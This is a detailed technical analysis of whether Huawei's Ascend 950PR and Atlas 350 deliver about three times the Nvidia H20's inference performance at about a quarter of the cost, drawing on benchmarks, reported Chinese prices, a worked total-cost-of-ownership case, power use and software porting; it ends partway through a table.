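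Mixture-of-experts models can weaken the Atlas 350's performance even in prefill. On the roofline model, memory bandwidth limits the card in FP8 work below 574 operations per byte, while the H20's threshold is 74. With a dense 8-bit model, the Atlas 350 passes its threshold once it processes 287 tokens together. Liu's model needs far less arithmetic per token relative to the weights read, so the Atlas 350 must process about 5,200 tokens together to reach its threshold, and the H20 about 670. An operator can reach 5,200 by combining several prompts, but some users would have to wait. Short prompts processed one at a time would leave much of the Atlas 350's arithmetic capacity idle.

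### Splitting prefill and decode between chips

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. An operator who buys both can send each prompt to a 950PR, which reads it and builds the KV cache. The 950PR passes the cache over the network to a 950DT, which writes the answer. The 950PR's low memory bandwidth matters little in this arrangement because the chip does no decode.

In the 8-bit example with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, each request would take 1.4 seconds of chip time on a 950PR and 0.6 seconds on a 950DT. The total is 2.0 seconds, against 4.4 on the H20, so the combination could complete 2.2 times as many requests per chip. A single user would get the answer in about 10 seconds, compared with 12.5 on the H20 and 26.4 on the Atlas 350 alone.

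The 950DT could achieve the same without the 950PR. On Huawei's figures, its FP8 speed is 2.7 times the H20's in the Atlas 650E and 3.1 times in the SuperPoD, and its bandwidth equals the H20's. On paper, these figures would easily support a claim that the 950DT is roughly three times as fast as the H20 in prefill and equal to it in decode. Splitting prefill and decode between the two chips makes sense mainly if the 950PR is much cheaper, since the split lets the operator reserve the 950DT's scarcer memory for the work that needs it. It also prevents long prompts from interrupting answers that are already being generated.

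Moving the cache is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Huawei gives each chip in the Atlas 650E a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, which would transfer the example's 1.3 GB cache in 26 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for prefill. The transfer time is harder to predict inside a large SuperPoD. Epoch AI points out that distant chips communicate through shared links and that Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between pairs of chips, so the operator would benefit from keeping the prefill and decode chips close together.

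Choosing the right number of each chip is harder. The example needs about 2.2 times as many 950PRs as 950DTs, but if the answers grew to 1,500 tokens, it would need only about three-quarters as many. A large operator can shift requests between groups of machines as traffic changes. A company that buys a few cards has much less room to do this, and if it buys only the Atlas 350, it can't split the stages this way.

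The serving software also has to manage the two groups and the transfer between them. *ASAP* (2026) describes a system of this kind for mixture-of-experts models on Huawei's CloudMatrix384. It sends prompts of more than 32,000 tokens to separate groups reserved for prefill, and runs attention and the experts on different chips. But this is specialised software on a system of 384 linked chips, and many operators would instead use vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, through its Ascend plugin. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the plugin replaces substantial parts of vLLM and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, depending on the version. A buyer would have to check that the required version can split the stages on the Ascend 950.

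Nvidia's customers can also divide the work. Liu describes a deployment by the research group LMSYS and the Chinese company Ant Group that runs both stages on H20s but arranges the model differently for each. An operator could also keep H20s for decode, where they are strong, and add a few faster GPUs for prefill. Huawei would then have little advantage from the H20's slow prefill.

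## Checking the performance figure against measured results

Around the start of December 2026, the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and DeepSeek published speeds for large models running on the Ascend 950DT. Neither result directly tests the South Korean claim, which is about the 950PR. The 950PR has the same processor silicon as the 950DT but little more than a third of the memory bandwidth, so these results can give some idea of its speed in prefill but not in decode.

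### MiniMax's M4 and the GB300

MiniMax announced its M4 model on 4 December. *딥시크·미니맥스 화웨이 어센드로 대형 모델 서비스…시간당 매출은 블랙웰의 37%* (송, 2026) reports that each 950DT processed 1,589 tokens a second while each user received 100 a second. MiniMax claims that this is three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, at the same speed per user on the GB300, a leading Nvidia Blackwell chip. That would put Kimi K3.1 at about 530 tokens a second per chip. MiniMax took the Kimi figure from SemiAnalysis.

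The multiple happens to match the "three times" in the Korean reports, but it compares two models as well as two chips. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax redesigned the model's attention so that each token needs a quarter of the KV cache it needed in the previous version, and it credits the redesign with an eightfold increase in decode throughput. It also keeps most of the cache on solid-state drives, which frees the chip's memory for other uses. Changes this large can easily outweigh the difference between two chips, and MiniMax itself attributes M4's lead to the model's architecture. MiniMax would have to run M4 on both chips to isolate the effect of the hardware.

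Nvidia's GB300 ran models that rival MiniMax M4, according to the summary of Downing (2026). The article's headline, *Huawei's Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, could give the impression that both chips ran M4.

The coverage leaves out the number format and the length of the context. If the 1,589 tokens are all output, the other figures work out to about 16 users per chip at once. The 1,589 figure is an average over a group of chips, since M4's weights would fill at least ten 950DTs even in a 4-bit format. That count assumes 144 GB per chip. MiniMax probably had this version in mind, because it says the 950DT has half the memory of the GB300, which has 288 GB. A buyer of Huawei's Atlas 650E server would get 96 GB per chip and have less room for users' caches.

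### DeepSeek's live service

DeepSeek's figures come from a service with real users. On 1 December the company released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the program that runs its models, together with operating data for its V4.1 Flash model running on a 950DT system. 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second. The data cover two hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

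The wait is short because the chips did not have to process most of the text. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in the KV cache from earlier requests, which leaves about 2,800 new tokens in an average prompt. Each card can process 26,030 new tokens a second, so it would need about 0.1 seconds for those tokens, compared with about 3.8 seconds for the whole prompt if none of it were cached.

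Traffic like this weakens the case for the 950PR, whose advantage over the H20 is in prefill. In the earlier 8,000-token example, the H20 came out ahead once only an eighth of the prompt was new. About one thirty-sixth of DeepSeek's input was new, although the result for a particular service also depends on how long its answers are.

DeepSeek also published hourly revenue per card. It was 117.9 yuan for the 950DT and 318.1 yuan for a competing chip, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. The 37% figure comes from this comparison, which 송 reports as $17.60 against $47.50 for Nvidia's Blackwell. DeepSeek did not name the competing chip, but 赵 infers that it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200 because DeepInfer's hardware requirements include that family of chips.

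Revenue also depends on prices and on the cache. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. Using those prices, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) calculates that a card reading prompts at full load would bring in 158.8 yuan an hour, about 41% of it from text the card did not have to process. The article also notes that the published revenue assumes 80% load and off-peak prices, and that the data cover only one model on one type of machine.

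Even so, if DeepSeek applied the same prices and the same mix of requests to both chips, the 37% ratio is a price-weighted average of their speed ratios for different kinds of work. It fits the figures for the separate stages. 大G看科技 gives about 26,000 tokens a second in prefill on the 950DT and 78,000 on the Nvidia chip, a ratio of 33%, and 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives 42% for decode. On this model and with DeepSeek's software, one Nvidia chip therefore did the work of about 2.7 950DTs.

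A company that downloads DeepInfer is unlikely to reproduce the live results immediately. 송 reports that the public version is for offline inference and lacks KV cache storage, separation of prefill from decode, and load balancing between copies of the model. Offline, all the requests are available at the start, so the operator can fill every batch, and nobody is waiting for a particular answer. A live service receives requests unevenly, needs spare capacity for busy periods and has to keep batches small enough for answers to arrive at a reasonable speed. The same chip therefore usually produces more tokens a second offline than it can for live users.

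*DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (卜) describes the systems DeepSeek has built around its chips for live use. Machines with eight cards handle prefill, while linked systems of 64 to 128 cards handle decode. A separate storage system keeps cached text for three days for AI agents and seven days for chatbot users. Without such storage, a company would recompute far more of its input, and its users would wait longer for the first token.

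### The 950DT and the B200 on the same model

DeepSeek's repository also contains charts that compare the 950DT with the B200 under identical settings. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article on 钛媒体, gives values read off these charts, so they are approximate. Both tests used 64 cards, a context of about 130,000 tokens, and speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. The charts assume three guesses at a time and an acceptance rate of 75%.

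| Users per card | 950DT, output tokens a second per card | B200, output tokens a second per card | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The 950DT's specifications give it 18% of the B200's FP8 speed and half its memory bandwidth. With eight users per card, the two perform almost equally, probably because communication between cards and other fixed delays take up much of the time. As the number of users grows, the B200's performance rises far more. At 256 users, the 950DT delivers less than half the B200's performance. This gap is larger than the difference in bandwidth alone would explain, which suggests that the 950DT's arithmetic speed has also become a limit.

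A salesperson could honestly quote 93% or 36% from the same chart. The contributor estimates that DeepSeek's live service ran at about 64 users per card, because its users received 138 tokens a second, close to the chart's 130 at that load. DeepSeek has not published the actual number. If the estimate is right, the relevant share is about 47%.

The chart also shows how strongly throughput depends on the model. At 100 tokens a second per user, the level in MiniMax's comparison, V4.1 Flash would produce roughly 8,800 tokens a second on each 950DT, while M4 produced 1,589 on the same type of chip. The contexts and settings may differ, but this more than fivefold gap between models on one type of chip is larger than the threefold gap MiniMax reported between its model on Huawei's chip and Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's.

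In prefill, the 950DT processed about 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second, depending on how many it handled together, and the B200 processed about 79,500 to 87,500. The 950DT ran at about 37% of the B200's speed throughout, twice what the chips' FP8 speeds would suggest. The contributor attributes this to the B200 not using all its arithmetic capacity, partly because DeepSeek arranges prefill to reduce communication between cards.

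Huawei's 2.87 is probably also a ratio of peak speeds, so the Atlas 350's measured lead over the H20 could fall well short of that figure, just as the B200's measured lead fell short of its lead in peak speed. The B200 can do about 560 FP8 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 200 for the 950DT. Against the H20, the Atlas 350 would be the card with spare computing capacity, since it can do nearly eight times as many operations per byte. DeepSeek's charts cover one model, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the Atlas 350's shortfall.

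One of DeepSeek's measurements comes close to Huawei's multiple. 赵 cites a speed of 425 TFLOPS on the Ascend 950 for sparse attention in prefill, which is attention computed over only selected earlier tokens. If DeepSeek's program does this step in a 16-bit format, that is 2.87 times the H20's peak speed. But this is only one step of prefill, and a user has to wait for all of them.

DeepSeek is not a neutral tester. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), it needs Huawei because it cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, and Huawei needs a leading AI developer to prove its chips. But DeepSeek has tuned its software for both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips and published results in which Huawei's chip clearly loses. This makes its comparison more credible than if Huawei's chip had won, though outsiders still need to repeat it.

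| | MiniMax | DeepSeek, live service | DeepSeek, charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the 950DT | M4 | V4.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
| Nvidia comparison | Kimi K3.1 on the GB300 | V4.1 Flash, probably on the B200 or GB200 | V4.1 Flash on the B200 |
| Number format | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Context length | Not reported | 98,000 input tokens on average | About 130,000 tokens |
| Users per card | About 16, calculated | About 64, estimated | 8 to 256 |
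| Output tokens a second per user | 100 | 138 | About 330 down to 39 |
| Wait for the first token | Not reported | 277 milliseconds (median), 459 milliseconds (90th percentile) | Not reported |
| 950DT relative to Nvidia | 3 times, with different models | 37%, by revenue | 93% to 36% in decode, about 37% in prefill |

### Independent tests and the 950PR

Shan and Patel, who work for SemiAnalysis, tested a 950PR in October 2026. Their chip had 28 matrix cores, like the one on the Atlas 350, and 128 GB of memory. They measured, for example, how long its cores wait for data. The wait rose from 134 nanoseconds with few cores working to 182 with 56. Such tests help engineers write faster programs, but nobody can convert the results into tokens a second for a whole model. Their article also describes many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, because Huawei sorts processors and memory by quality. A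 buyer needs to know which variant a supplier tested and which one it will deliver.

A search of arXiv, the main repository for AI papers, found no test of a 950PR against an H20 on the same model. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark of AI chips, but its *AI Inference Overview* covered neither chip in its 22 July snapshot, which listed four Nvidia products and one from AMD. A result could still exist elsewhere, such as in the industry benchmark MLPerf or at a Chinese testing institute.

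SemiAnalysis may also provide some of the missing measurements. In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that they had Huawei results for DeepSeek V4 and planned to compare them with the H200 and B200 using the same test program. But their article analysed the 950DT, so the comparison may not cover the chip in the Korean claim.

In early 2025, DeepSeek researchers put the Ascend 910C at 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. The article does not name a model, batch size or latency limit. Combined with SemiAnalysis's estimate for the H20, that would put the 910C at about half the H20's speed, but Huawei Cloud later claimed it was three to four times as fast as the H20. The workloads and systems were probably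 very different, but the size of the gap shows that a buyer can learn little from either figure without the test conditions. Neither figure applies to the Ascend 950, which has a new processor.

### A test that a buyer could run

A buyer can test the claim by running its own model on an Atlas 350, an H20 and any other Nvidia chip it is considering. Before the test, the buyer should set an accuracy target on its own tasks and let each supplier use the fastest number format that meets it. Huawei could then use FP4 where the answers remain good enough, and Nvidia could keep weights in 4 bits on the H20. Requiring FP16 on both chips would be simpler, but the buyer may never run models that way.

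The requests should come from the buyer's own records, with the original prompt lengths, answer lengths and arrival times. They should also keep the original repetition, because caching can greatly change the result. The buyer should count new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens separately. Including cached tokens raises DeepSeek's prefill rate on the 950DT from 26,030 to 929,600 tokens a second, although the chip does no more work.

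A performance comparison needs a latency limit because a chip can achieve higher throughput by making users wait longer. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) shows this on a smaller Nvidia chip running a model of about 70 billion weights, with prompts of about 512 tokens and answers of 256. The chip produced 16 tokens a second when handling one request at a time and 128 when handling 16 at once. But the time within which 95% of requests received their first token rose from 0.8 to 11 seconds. With 24 requests at once, it reached 37 seconds, and throughput fell to 121 tokens a second. A supplier who reported only the highest throughput would choose the result for 16 requests, even if 11 seconds was too long for the buyer's customers.

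The buyer might require that 95% of users receive the first token within two seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. The tester would then raise the load until the chip missed either limit, and record the highest throughput at which it met both. In its overview, SemiAnalysis similarly compares chips at 30 tokens a second per user.

Speculative decoding needs particular care because the number of correct guesses depends on the text. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei publishes the time for a whole decode step and leaves customers to multiply by the number of tokens their own texts yield per step. That is a sensible way to report a benchmark, but a buyer can measure the speed directly by running real requests. The test should not fix the acceptance rate at 75%, as DeepSeek's charts do.

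Software can change the result within weeks. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X ran DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 100 times as fast 26 days after the model's release as on the first day. The starting point was exceptionally poor, but even the B200's output per megawatt rose by about 1.7 times in six weeks at 50 tokens a second per user. Both suppliers should have equal time to tune their software, and the buyer should record the software versions and repeat the test shortly before signing a contract. The buyer should also run each test several times. In the L20 study, two of three identical runs reached roughly 130 tokens a second and the third reached 121, so a difference of a few per cent between chips means little.

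Tokens per second per chip is the relevant measure for Huawei's performance claim, but chips can rank differently on tokens per watt and tokens per won. To calculate tokens per watt, the buyer should measure the power of the whole server, including fans and network equipment. The measurement should include quiet periods, because the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew 203 watts with no program running. To calculate tokens per won, the buyer should divide the system's lifetime output by its total cost of ownership.

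For the performance claim to hold, the 950PR must deliver about 2.87 times as many tokens a second per chip as the H20, at the same accuracy and within the same latency limit. With a 10% allowance for measurement error, a result of at least 2.6 times would confirm "three times" for the buyer's workload. It would confirm the general claim only if it held for long answers as well as long prompts. A result near 1.7 times, the paper estimate for an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer in 8 bits, would be a substantial lead but would refute "three times" for that workload. If the 950PR reached the claimed multiple only in prefill, that would be a good argument for using it as a prefill chip, but not for calling its inference performance three times the H20's.

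## Checking what one quarter of the cost could mean

The phrase "about one quarter of the cost" has at least three plausible meanings. If the 950PR costs a quarter as much as an H20, Huawei is claiming about 11.5 times as much performance for the same money. If the quarter is the cost per unit of performance, the buyer gets four times as much performance for the same money, and the 950PR costs about 0.72 times as much as an H20 (2.87 ÷ 4). The comparison might also be with a more expensive Nvidia chip, such as the H200.

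### Reported prices

All the useful prices are from China, and most come from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. In early 2024, some distributors advertised single H20s at about 110,000 yuan and others sold servers with eight of them for 1.4 million yuan, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. By December 2025, the H20 was no longer available. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) gives its earlier price as about 1.2 million yuan for a module of eight, or 150,000 yuan per chip, and the expected price of an H200 module as 1.5 million yuan, or 187,500 yuan per chip. The H200 price matches the $27,000 per chip in SiliconANGLE (2025). On the grey market, H200 modules cost more than 1.75 million yuan, according to StratNews Global.

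BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) puts the price of the 950PR at about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) per card in March 2026, and about 70,000 yuan ($9,700) for a premium version with faster HBM memory. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which also relies on Reuters, reported in September that the 950PR's price had risen from around 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000.

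Tom's Hardware, citing BigGo Finance, lists the Atlas 350 at 111,000 yuan, about twice the price Reuters reported in March for a card with the same chip. Huawei may charge large customers such as ByteDance much less than it charges companies buying a few cards, or one of the figures may be wrong. Reuters' prices are better sourced, and its two reports, six months apart, roughly agree on the starting price.

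| Product | Date of report | Price per chip or card in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, single chip | Early 2024 | About 110,000 yuan | TechPowerUp |
| H20, in a module of eight | December 2025, for earlier sales | About 150,000 yuan | BNN Bloomberg |
| H200, in a module of eight | December 2025 | About 187,500 yuan | BNN Bloomberg |
| 950PR | March 2026 | About 50,000 yuan | BNN Bloomberg |
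| 950PR, premium version | March 2026 | About 70,000 yuan | BNN Bloomberg |
| Atlas 350 | March 2026 | 111,000 yuan | Tom's Hardware |
| 950PR | September 2026 | More than 80,000 yuan | TrendForce |
| 950DT | September 2026 | More than 250,000 yuan | TrendForce |

### Which meaning fits the prices

The next table compares each 950PR price with the December 2025 prices for the H20 and H200. The middle column divides the price ratio by Huawei's performance figure of 2.87, assuming that figure is correct. A result near 25% would fit the claim.

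| Huawei price | Share of the H20's price | Share of the H20's cost per unit of performance | Share of the H200's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 yuan (950PR, March) | 33% | 12% | 27% |
| 70,000 yuan (premium version, March) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| 80,000 yuan (950PR, September) | 53% | 19% | 43% |
| 111,000 yuan (Atlas 350, March) | 74% | 26% | 59% |

None of the prices is a quarter of the H20's, which would be 37,500 yuan. The lowest reported price is a third higher than that. The ratio comes close, at 28%, only if the lowest price for the 950PR is compared with $25,000, the top of Tom's Hardware's range for the H20. Huawei could in theory charge less in South Korea than in China, but it had little reason to, because its Chinese prices were rising and it was short of chips. Lockwood cites a Huawei announcement that strong domestic demand would prevent a full expansion abroad.

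"One quarter of the cost" most likely means a quarter of the H20's cost per unit of performance. The Atlas 350 comes to 26% on that measure, and Huawei gave the 2.87 figure for that product. This is an inference from reported prices, because neither Huawei nor the available accounts of the ETNews report explain the calculation. It also depends on the least reliable price in the table.

The March price of the 950PR is also close to a quarter of the H200's, but if the claim refers to the H200, the sentence in the July reports switched from one Nvidia chip to another halfway through. The match is also weak evidence because Nvidia sells chips at many prices, so one of them will often cost about four times as much as a given Huawei card. For example, the premium version's price of 70,000 yuan is about a quarter of the $40,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's B300.

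A buyer who takes "one quarter of the cost" to mean the price and then multiplies by 2.87 may be counting the performance advantage twice. The 2.87 figure is also too high for many workloads. For the earlier example of an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer in 8 bits, the paper estimate put the Atlas 350's output at 1.7 times the H20's. With that output, the Atlas 350 would do 2.3 times as much work as the H20 for the same money at 111,000 yuan and 3.2 times as much at 80,000 yuan. Both would be good results for Huawei, but they are far below the 11.5 times that comes from multiplying 2.87 by four.

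### The 950DT costs more than the H20

None of these meanings fits the 950DT, the chip in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. At 250,000 yuan, it costs about 1.7 times as much as the H20 did. TrendForce reports that this price was 20% to 50% higher than Huawei had quoted two months earlier, so the July price was roughly 167,000 to 208,000 yuan, which was still more than the price of an H20.

The 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, so at the September price decode costs about 1.7 times as much per token as on the H20, counting only the chips. Lockwood lists versions of the 950DT with 28, 32 or 36 matrix cores, which on paper are 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as the H20 in FP8, so prefill costs about 0.5 to 0.6 times as much per token. The mixed example above costs about 0.65 to 0.76 times as much, assuming every version matches the H20's decode speed.

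The 950DT and the 950PR share the same processor silicon, so most of the price difference probably comes from the memory. Reuters' sources described the standard 950PR's memory as traditional DDR, which supports Epoch AI's view that it is not true HBM. The 950DT needs HBM, which Chinese chipmakers often buy through grey-market channels at several times the price outside China, according to TrendForce. A buyer therefore can't get the 950DT's decode speed at the 950PR's price. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At 250,000 yuan, or about $36,000, the 950DT has little more than half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

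### No published Korean price

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published South Korean price for the 950PR, the 950DT, the Atlas 350 or the SuperPoD. *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported on 27 November, citing DIGITIMES, that deliveries to South Korea had begun. Some customers have therefore presumably received quotations.

Chinese prices are a poor guide to those quotations. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States but about $1 million in China, because US export controls have made it scarce there, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Scarcity may also have raised the Chinese prices of the H20 and H200, and a Korean distributor would add its own margin to Huawei's. Memory costs have also shortened the time that quotations stay valid. A buyer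 should ask how long a price is valid and whether it covers a bare card, a server or a cluster.

### A worked case for total cost of ownership

권 expected Huawei to use total cost of ownership as its main selling point in South Korea. The case below compares a server with eight Atlas 350 cards to one with eight H20s over four years. Both servers run, in 8 bits, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples. The model fits on a single card of either kind, so neither server needs an expensive network to split it across cards.

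The Atlas 350 cards cost 80,000 yuan each, the September price for a 950PR card, and the H20s cost 150,000 yuan each. The price of the rest of the server comes from TechPowerUp's 2024 figures. Eight H20s at 110,000 yuan each would cost 880,000 yuan, leaving 520,000 yuan of the 1.4 million yuan server price for the processors, memory, casing and seller's margin. The case uses this amount, about $74,000, for both servers. The Atlas 350 draws up to 600 watts and the H20 about 400.

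The other inputs are assumptions that a buyer should replace with its own quotations:

- 7 yuan and 1,400 won to the dollar
- industrial electricity at 180 won per kilowatt-hour, or about 13 cents
- 2 kilowatts for everything in the server except the accelerators
- another 40% of electricity for cooling and power losses
- $15,000 per server for network equipment
- support at 5% of the hardware price each year
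- full power at all hours for four years

| Cost over four years | Atlas 350 server | H20 server |
|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators | $91,000 | $171,000 |
| Rest of the server | $74,000 | $74,000 |
| Network | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Electricity, including cooling | $43,000 | $33,000 |
| Support | $36,000 | $52,000 |
| Total | $259,000 | $345,000 |

The Atlas 350 server costs 75% as much as the H20 server, although its accelerators cost only 53% as much. If the cards cost 111,000 yuan each, the server would cost 88% as much. At 37,500 yuan, a quarter of the H20's price, it would cost 58% as much. Even if the cards were free, it would cost 43% as much. On these assumptions, no card price would bring the total cost of ownership per server down to a quarter of the H20 server's.

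The ratio is more favourable to Huawei for a given amount of work. If the Atlas 350 has 1.7 times the H20's output, its total cost per request is 44% of the H20's, and with the full 2.87 times it would be 26%. Huawei or a distributor could have arrived at "one quarter" by dividing total cost of ownership by performance, without using the doubtful price of 111,000 yuan. But so many of the inputs are assumptions that the match could easily be a coincidence.

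On these figures, the Atlas 350 is cheaper than the H20 as long as it does more than 75% as much work per server. When only 1,000 of the 8,000 prompt tokens were new, the H20 completed about 1.3 times as many requests, so the Atlas 350 did about 77% as much work. A service with heavily repeated prompts would save almost nothing, while one with long, new prompts and short answers could save more than half.

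The table leaves out rent for data centre space. Operators often charge by the power a customer reserves, so rent would roughly follow the electricity figures.

### Electricity and heat

Industry observers quoted by ETNews worried about the power consumption and heat of Huawei's chips. Electricity makes up 17% of the Atlas 350 server's total cost and 10% of the H20 server's, so it alone is unlikely to determine which server costs less. Doubling the electricity rate would raise the Atlas 350 server's cost from 75% to 80% of the H20 server's.

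Huawei's chip can use more or less electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, depending on the workload. On the case's assumptions, the Atlas 350 server draws 6.8 kilowatts before cooling and the H20 server draws 5.2. The Atlas 350 therefore uses 23% less electricity per request if it produces 1.7 times the H20's output, but 31% more if their output is equal. These figures assume that the cards run at their rated power. Cards usually draw less while waiting for data from memory, so a buyer would need to measure both servers under its own workload to find the actual difference.

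The next table also includes the smallest version of the SuperPoD.

| | H20 server | Atlas 350 server | SuperPoD cabinet with 64 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power before cooling | 5.2 kW | 6.8 kW | About 100 kW |
| Peak FP8 speed per kilowatt | 0.46 PFLOPS | 0.95 PFLOPS | 0.59 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 6.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s |

Both Huawei products do more arithmetic per kilowatt than the H20, but the H20 reads memory far more efficiently. The concern about power is therefore well founded for decode but much weaker for prefill. The SuperPoD's figures may include network equipment that the server figures don't.

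Heat can be a problem even where the electricity bill is small, because every rack can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat. A 20-kilowatt rack can support three of the H20 servers but only two of the Atlas 350 servers. The two Atlas 350 servers would still do slightly more work than the three H20 servers on the mixed workload, but much less on decode alone. The Atlas 350 has no fans, according to Lockwood's specifications, so the server has to blow enough air across each card to remove up to 600 watts of heat. A single SuperPoD cabinet needs about five times as much power as the 20-kilowatt rack. Many existing data centres would have to install new power lines and cooling for it, which the worked case does not include.

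According to Financial News, Huawei Korea has argued that linking thousands of chips brings performance, including power efficiency, to levels comparable with Nvidia's. Linking chips can reduce the time they spend waiting for one another, but the links also use power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that CloudMatrix384, Huawei's previous large system, draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and uses 2.5 times as much for each arithmetic operation. It needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. The Ascend 950 is a newer design, so the ratios may have improved. But Patel and colleagues considered the inefficiency tolerable because China has plenty of electricity, and a Korean operator with a fixed grid connection may not be able to accept it.

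CloudMatrix384 also gives some idea of what the rest of a large system costs. Lockwood lists its price as $8.2 million, or about $21,400 per chip. According to TrendForce, a board with the same 910C chip sold for around 90,000 yuan, or $12,900, at the start of 2026. The dates differ, but cabinets, networking and everything else appear to add about two thirds to the price of the boards. For a SuperPoD cabinet, 64 chips at 250,000 yuan each would cost $2.3 million, and adding two thirds would bring the total to about $3.8 million.

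### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

The worked case assumes that both servers run the buyer's software equally well from the first day, but most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). The more directly a buyer's own code programs the chip, the more the buyer has to change.

Applications that send prompts to a model over a network need few changes because they don't use the chip directly. Models written in PyTorch, the most common framework for AI, can run on Ascend chips through a plugin that passes PyTorch's operations to CANN. The serving program vLLM also has an Ascend plugin, though it lacks the features mentioned earlier. A company that runs a popular open model with standard settings may therefore only need to install different software and test it thoroughly.

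Custom kernels are much harder to move. A kernel is a small program that performs one step of a model's arithmetic on the chip, and engineers write their own when the standard versions are too slow or don't support a new type of model. How best to arrange the work depends on the chip's memory and cores, so a kernel written for an H20 has to be at least retuned and often rewritten. The buyer also has to replace monitoring tools, installation scripts and the software that moves data between chips. Models stored in Nvidia's NVFP4 format have to be converted to a format the Ascend 950 supports, then tested again for accuracy.

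Huawei has tried to make this work more familiar. According to BNN Bloomberg, large Chinese customers were much happier with the 950PR than with the 910C, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* describes CANN Next, a version of Huawei's software that lets developers write in a style close to CUDA while tuning settings such as the number of threads for Huawei's chips. The Ascend 950 hardware also helps by supporting SIMT, the approach CUDA programs are built around, in which many threads carry out the same instruction on different data.

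A familiar programming style makes kernels easier to translate, but existing CUDA programs may still need changes and may not run at full speed. The satisfied customers were companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have far more engineers for this work than most buyers.

### The tools that DeepSeek released with Huawei

DeepSeek released a set of free programming tools for the Ascend 950 on 30 September 2026, with support from Huawei. The tools run on top of CANN. According to *딥시크, 화웨이 어센드용 오픈소스 도구로 쿠다 장벽 겨냥…엔비디아 성능 비교는 빠졌다* (송, 2026), each corresponds to a tool DeepSeek had already made for Nvidia chips. DeepGEMM-Ascend handles matrix multiplication in 16, 8 and 4 bits and uses the same commands as the Nvidia version, so a program that calls DeepGEMM can keep most of its code. DeepEP-Ascend moves data between chips for mixture-of-experts models, sending each token to its experts and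 combining the results.

The release also added direct support for the Ascend 950 to TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A developer describes the calculation, and the software generates code for the chip and decides much of the order in which the steps run. TileLang also supports Nvidia chips, so a company that writes its kernels in it has less to redo, and spends less, when it switches to Huawei or away from it.

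These tools help most if a buyer runs DeepSeek's models or others with a similar design. A company that has spent years writing its own CUDA kernels would still have to rewrite them, in TileLang or something else. DeepSeek and Huawei optimised the tools on a system of 128 linked chips, so a buyer with a few Atlas 350 cards in an ordinary server would gain little from the communication software. DeepSeek reported that some tests came close to the limits of the hardware but did not publish a comparison with Nvidia alongside the tools.

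### How much engineering would cancel the saving

The saving in the worked case sets a budget for this software work. Searches found no published figure for the cost of moving a service to Ascend, so suppose an engineer costs $100,000 a year, including overheads. The small buyer has one Atlas 350 server, and the large buyer has 125 servers with 1,000 cards. The table shows how much engineering each could pay for over four years before using up its saving compared with H20s doing the same work.

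| Work done by an Atlas 350 server | Saving per server | Small buyer (8 cards) | Large buyer (1,000 cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
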